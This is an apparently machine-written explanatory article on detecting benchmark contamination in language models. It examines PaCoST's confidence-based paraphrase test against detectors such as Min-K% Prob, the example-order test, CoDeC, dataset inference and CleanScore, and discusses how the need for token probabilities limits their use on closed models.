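### Whether confidence can reveal what accuracy misses

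Unlike the leak experiments, which measured accuracy, PaCoST compares a model's confidence on original and paraphrased questions. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a contaminated model will be more confident when answering the original question, even if it is equally accurate on both.

This could matter for StableLM, which might have answered a leaked problem correctly under both wordings and still given "Yes" a higher probability after the original. The WMDP experiment offers some support, since PaCoST detected contamination in the fine-tuned Llama while the simplified variant, which judges the correct answer, missed it. But Opoku and Banahene did not measure P(True) in their leaked models, so it is unknown whether PaCoST would have detected the contamination.

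One study ran what it calls a PaCoST-style test on five open models whose exposure to the benchmarks it had not manipulated. For 200 items from each of GSM8K and ARC, it compared the average log probability per token of the model's answer to the original question with that of its answers to two rewrites. The difference was significant for one of the ten model-benchmark pairs, Phi-3-mini on ARC (p = 0.017). Phi-3-mini's accuracy was nearly the same on both versions, 59.5% and 59.8%.

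There is only weak evidence for Opoku and Banahene's conclusion that Phi-3-mini recognises the published wording but chooses the same options anyway, though it is possible. The result is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, which requires p below 0.005. Their p-values appear to be two-sided, and only higher confidence on the original counts as a flag, so about one in five sets of ten clean pairs would contain at least one flag by chance. The wording itself could also make the model more confident on the original.

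This comparison also doesn't show how well PaCoST works, because it uses the probability of the answer itself, which Zhang and colleagues rejected in favour of P(True). The true exposure of most of these models is unknown, so the nine non-significant results can't be scored as correct or as misses.

### Exposure, recognition and inflation

Exposure, recognition and inflation are easily confused. Exposure means that the benchmark was in the model's training data. Recognition means that exposure has made the model respond differently to the published wording than to a paraphrase, for example with more confidence. Inflation means that exposure has raised the model's benchmark score. PaCoST tests for recognition as evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure inflation.

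Exposure can even lower a score. In their first attempt to contaminate StableLM on ARC, Opoku and Banahene trained it on questions followed by a letter, such as "Answer: A." The model learned the training records well, but its accuracy on the leaked items fell by 18 points. The scoring method compared the probabilities of the option texts without ever showing the model lettered options, and training had made the model favour whichever option came first. The researchers treat this as a failed leak, but the model was still exposed to the questions, and its lower score shows that the benefit of exposure depends on whether the leaked material suits the way the benchmark is scored.

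If the reading of Phi-3-mini is right, it shows recognition without inflation. StableLM shows inflation on GSM8K, but its accuracy gives no sign of recognition.

Measuring inflation directly requires comparing accuracy on the same items with and without exposure. Singh (2026) did this in *LeakScale* with 2,048 new programming tasks, each depending on a private fact that the model couldn't work out. For each type of task, Singh trained two versions of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had one exposed and one unexposed version. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points in Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B.

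These gains averaged 6.33 points on the original wording and 6.28 on paraphrases, so comparing the two would have missed almost the entire effect. The design makes this result more likely, because each task has a unique key that stays the same in the paraphrase, and the model had learned to link that key to the answer. Ordinary benchmark questions have no such key, though a model could use their names and numbers in a similar way.

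Inflation also doesn't necessarily change which model comes out ahead. If all the models gained equally from exposure, their scores would be too high but their ranking would still be right. Xiao and Cheng ranked the 47 public models by their results on the original questions and again by their results on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Paraphrases can't remove an advantage that survives rewording, but the correlation was still 0.972 when the researchers used newly written questions instead.

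## How PaCoST compares with other contamination detectors

### Five requirements and the authors' table

Zhang and colleagues set out five requirements for a practical contamination detector:

1. It needs no access to the training data.
2. It detects both question-and-answer and answer-only contamination.
3. It works even when the trained text is very short, such as a single option letter.
4. Its results stay the same under reasonable changes to prompts and settings.
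5. It has no adjustable threshold.

PaCoST assesses its own method and six other detectors against this list of criteria. String matching searches the training data for the test questions. Guided-Prompting and the Data Contamination Quiz test whether a model can reproduce or recognise the benchmark's wording. Min-K% Prob measures the probability the model assigns to that wording, and the example-order test measures the probability it assigns to the published order of the questions. CDD checks whether a model's repeated answers to the same question are unusually similar.

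| Detector | No training data | Both types | Short text | Stable | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Min-K% Prob | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Guided-Prompting | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Example-order test | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| CDD | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Data Contamination Quiz | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PaCoST | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

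Only PaCoST meets all five criteria. Its authors wrote the list with the weaknesses of existing detectors in mind, so this outcome was likely. Some of the marks are also questionable.

PaCoST does have a threshold, a p-value of 0.05. PaCoST argues that this threshold stays the same for every model and benchmark, while a cut-off on raw probabilities would need adjusting each time. That distinction is reasonable, but the table marks the example-order test as failing and Guided-Prompting as passing, even though both use p-values.

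The paper's table marks the Data Contamination Quiz as able to handle answer-only contamination, which contradicts the appendix. The appendix attributes the quiz's poor results to answer-only training, which doesn't teach the model the question wording it must recognise in the quiz.

The list also leaves out two important practical requirements. First, a detector should work on models that return only text. PaCoST would fail because it needs token probabilities, while string matching, Guided-Prompting, CDD and the quiz would pass. Second, a detector should distinguish exposure from other causes of the same signal, such as a wording effect.

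### How three rivals did on the authors' data

The authors tested three of the six other detectors on the models they had fine-tuned on WMDP answers. Guided-Prompting gives a model the beginning of a test item and asks for the rest, once with a prompt that names the dataset and once with a general prompt. If the completions are significantly closer to the real text when the prompt names the dataset, this counts as evidence of contamination.

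Guided-Prompting was right in only two of eight cases. It missed both contaminated models and flagged both original models on both sets of questions, with p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³. The PaCoST paper attributes the false alarms to the method's sensitivity to prompts. They disappeared after fine-tuning, perhaps because the models no longer tended to complete text. The fine-tuned Llama replied with a single option letter, so it couldn't reproduce a question under either prompt.

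The Data Contamination Quiz shows a model an item's original text among reworded versions and asks it to pick the original. On the fine-tuned Llama, its accuracy was 0.5 on trained items and 0.39 on untrained ones. If accuracy here means the share of items classified correctly, the quiz flagged more of the untrained items than of the trained ones. A model can pick the right option by luck, so researchers generally use such quizzes to judge whole datasets instead of single items (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*).

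Min-K% Prob uses the least probable tokens in a text, on the theory that text the model has seen contains fewer very improbable tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the bottom 20% of tokens and counted an item as contaminated if their average probability was above 0.1. On the fine-tuned Llama, the method flagged only 2% of the trained items and 3% of the untrained ones, so its accuracy was 0.02 on trained items and 0.97 on untrained ones.

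A lower threshold might have separated the two groups better. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a random item the model was trained on scores higher than a random item it wasn't trained on. The paper doesn't report the AUC, because anyone using the method on a real benchmark has to pick a threshold anyway.

The PaCoST paper also tested Min-K% on the answer alone. Accuracy rose to 0.86 on trained items but fell to 0.60 on untrained ones, because this version mostly detected correct answers.

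All of these comparisons used answer-only contamination, so detectors that look for traces of the question text had almost nothing to find. This is a fair test of one realistic case, but it doesn't show that PaCoST is better in general. The experiments also included a Llama model fine-tuned on questions and answers together, which would have given the other detectors a signal, but the paper reports only PaCoST's result for that model. The experiments did not include CDD or the example-order test.

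### Other ways to make the comparison

PaCoST can wrongly flag a model if the paraphrases are harder than the originals, and it can miss contamination if exposure to the originals also raises the model's confidence on the paraphrases. Other detectors use something other than paraphrases for comparison, so they have different weaknesses.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, by Oren, Meister and colleagues, introduced the example-order test. It compares the probability a model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns after the questions are shuffled. If the published order is arbitrary and the model is clean, that order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable of 100 orderings, which lets the test guarantee its rate of false alarms. The test doesn't reword the questions, so there is no wording effect.

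Oren and colleagues report that the order test reliably detects contamination in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, even when the test set has only 1,000 examples and appeared a few times in the training data. Opoku and Banahene, whose own method compares originals with rewrites, recommend the order test to anyone who wants positive proof of contamination.

But the test works only if the model was trained on the questions in their published order. Fine-tuning usually shuffles the training examples, so the test would probably miss the contamination that Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced. The guarantee also fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the questions get harder. Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks.

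Dataset inference compares the benchmark with a reference set of similar text that was certainly not in the model's training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) describe the procedure in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. The auditor computes several measures of how familiar each text is to the model, trains a simple classifier to combine them, and runs a t-test on texts that were not used to train the classifier. A significant result is evidence of exposure only if the two sets are alike in every other respect. Post-hoc dataset inference removes the need for real unseen text by having a language model write the reference set.

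CoDeC compares the average log probability a model gives an item with and without another item from the same dataset before it. An item from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model predict the next one. If the model has memorised the dataset, the added item helps little and can disrupt recall. The contamination score is the percentage of items that become less probable when another item comes first.

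In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 99.9% for separating whole datasets that models had trained on from datasets they had not, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. However, a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also got high contamination scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since the model may have trained on something very similar.

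The Zero-CoT Probe, from *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is designed to detect memorised answers that a model still gives when a question is reworded. It compares the model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on versions with different numbers, for which the memorised answers are wrong. The model must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), because a capable model would otherwise work out both versions correctly.

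One of their tests used competition problems from the training split of MATH, which Qwen2.5-Math is known to have trained on. Without reasoning, the model got 49% of the original questions right, 43% of the paraphrases and 31% of the versions with new numbers. Comparing only originals with paraphrases would have shown 6 points of that 18-point drop. On problems published after the model's training data ended, changing the numbers made no significant difference.

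Lan and colleagues also convert the p-value into a score that they call Contamination Confidence. For p below about 0.37, they compute

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

C = B / (B + 1)

where B is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination over the null hypothesis, and C is the resulting probability of contamination if the two were equally likely beforehand. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives B ≈ 2.5 and C ≈ 0.71. By this calculation, a PaCoST result that only just reaches significance is fairly weak evidence even for a real confidence gap, before any question of what caused it.

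Lan and colleagues create the probe's comparison questions by changing numbers, so their version works only for numerical problems. With closed models, they also have to rely on telling the model to skip its reasoning, which they expect may work less well in future.

CleanScore keeps the paraphrases but measures the wording effect separately, on private control questions that no model can have seen. Suppose that the gap in accuracy between originals and rewrites lies between L and U on the benchmark, and between L′ and U′ on the controls. The part of the gap due to exposure then lies between

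L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ

where ρ is the largest difference in wording effect that the auditor allows between the two sets of questions. For example, if the benchmark gap is between 2 and 8 points, the control gap is between −1 and 3, and ρ is 2, the result runs from −3 to 11 points. This includes zero, so the auditor can't claim contamination.

This caution leaves the method with low sensitivity. With the original settings, it would flag a ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. An auditor could use private controls with PaCoST too, by measuring the confidence gap on unpublished questions and their paraphrases.

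| Detector | What it compares | What the auditor needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaCoST | Original and paraphrased questions | Token probabilities | Higher confidence on the published wording |
| Example-order test | Published and shuffled order | Token probabilities, arbitrary published order | The benchmark was in the training data |
| Dataset inference | Benchmark and reference set | Token probabilities, closely matched unseen text | The benchmark was in the training data |
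| CoDeC | Items with and without another item first | Token probabilities | The model memorised this or similar data |
| Zero-CoT Probe | Original and changed numbers, without reasoning | Text answers, numerical questions | The model memorised answers |
| CleanScore | Originals and rewrites, on the benchmark and private controls | Right-or-wrong scores, private questions | A range for the advantage on the published wording |

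All of these methods judge a benchmark as a whole. PaCoST can't show which questions leaked, so it can't help someone remove them and keep the rest. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining several detectors to filter individual items, with a guaranteed limit on the share of contaminated items among those kept.

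### How detectors perform outside their original papers

In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues reported how dataset inference, its post-hoc version and CoDeC perform on small datasets and on models with several stages of training. The three detectors were right in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. PaCoST was not among them, so this figure does not estimate its accuracy.

In total, dataset inference was correct in 105 of 144 cases, the post-hoc version in 25 of 47 and CoDeC in 71 of 144, counting inconclusive results as failures. Dataset inference did best when the reference set matched well. On samples from the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases.

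Dataset inference did worse on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers document its training data. It wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, as contaminated at all three model sizes. The reference sets were the test questions of the same benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that small differences in difficulty or style caused the false alarms. It was right in 12 of the 18 tests on OLMo 2, while labeling every case clean would have been right in 15.

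PaCoST's wording effect is the same kind of problem, and the post-hoc method's results show how serious it can be when a language model writes the comparison text. A classifier given only the texts, with no information about the audited model, could tell real from machine-written text with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, and the detector was right in 12 of 32 cases. When the reference text came from a generator trained on far more data, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the detector was right in 23 of 32 cases. PaCoST checked whether its paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals, but not whether they could be distinguished from them in other ways.

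CoDeC's low score and its original AUC of 99.9% come from different tasks. The original study compared datasets from different sources, whereas Zarzecki and colleagues often used CoDeC to distinguish a dataset's training split from its test split. CoDeC gave both splits nearly the same score. PaCoST's results on the untrained WMDP questions suggest that its signal is more specific than CoDeC's, although many of those questions were on other subjects.

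Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, sorted the assumptions behind contamination detectors into eight types, and tested three. On pretraining text, detectors based on those three did little better than guessing, with average AUCs between 49% and 53%. Results on fine-tuning data varied widely, and one measure reached 99.4% on one medical dataset.

None of the three assumptions exactly matches PaCoST's. Of the eight, the two closest are that a model assigns much higher probability to text it has seen than to similar unseen text, and that it performs much better on a dataset it has seen than on a modified version. Fu and colleagues cite evidence against the first and regard the second as unverified.

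They also tried to classify single items, whereas PaCoST averages over hundreds, which can make a weak signal detectable. But every controlled test in the PaCoST paper used fine-tuning, and Fu and colleagues found that detection sometimes works well in that setting. The paper therefore provides little evidence about contamination from pretraining, where most accidental leaks would happen.

The comparison is even less certain for reasoning models, because Zhang and colleagues did not test PaCoST on them. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors and found that most came close to chance on some contaminated models.

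### Access to token probabilities

PaCoST needs the probability that a model assigns to "Yes", which anyone who can run an open-weight model can read directly. For a closed model, the probability is available only if the developer's API (the interface customers use) returns it. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncovering the Tells* that APIs for frontier models return little or no information about token probabilities, and that major providers increasingly restrict or disable it. PaCoST as published therefore can't be used on many of the models whose scores attract the most attention.

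An auditor could in principle estimate P(True) by asking the same yes-or-no question many times and counting the answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but a rough calculation suggests it could work. With 20 answers per question and a true probability of 0.92, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.06. For a gap like the one on the older questions in *MMBench-Live*, this extra noise would raise the number of items needed from roughly 290 to 430. The confidence step would also take 40 calls per item instead of two, and the API would have to sample answers at random from the model's unaltered probabilities.

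Detectors designed for text output avoid the problem but are not yet dependable on frontier models. Lau and colleagues built a text-only method, related to CoDeC, that checks whether extra examples change the model's most likely next token. Its AUC on 11 open models was 0.952, compared with 0.961 for CoDeC. They also tested it on five models through commercial APIs. The two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made their results unusable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the detector's scores on data they had probably seen were close to its scores on material from 2026.
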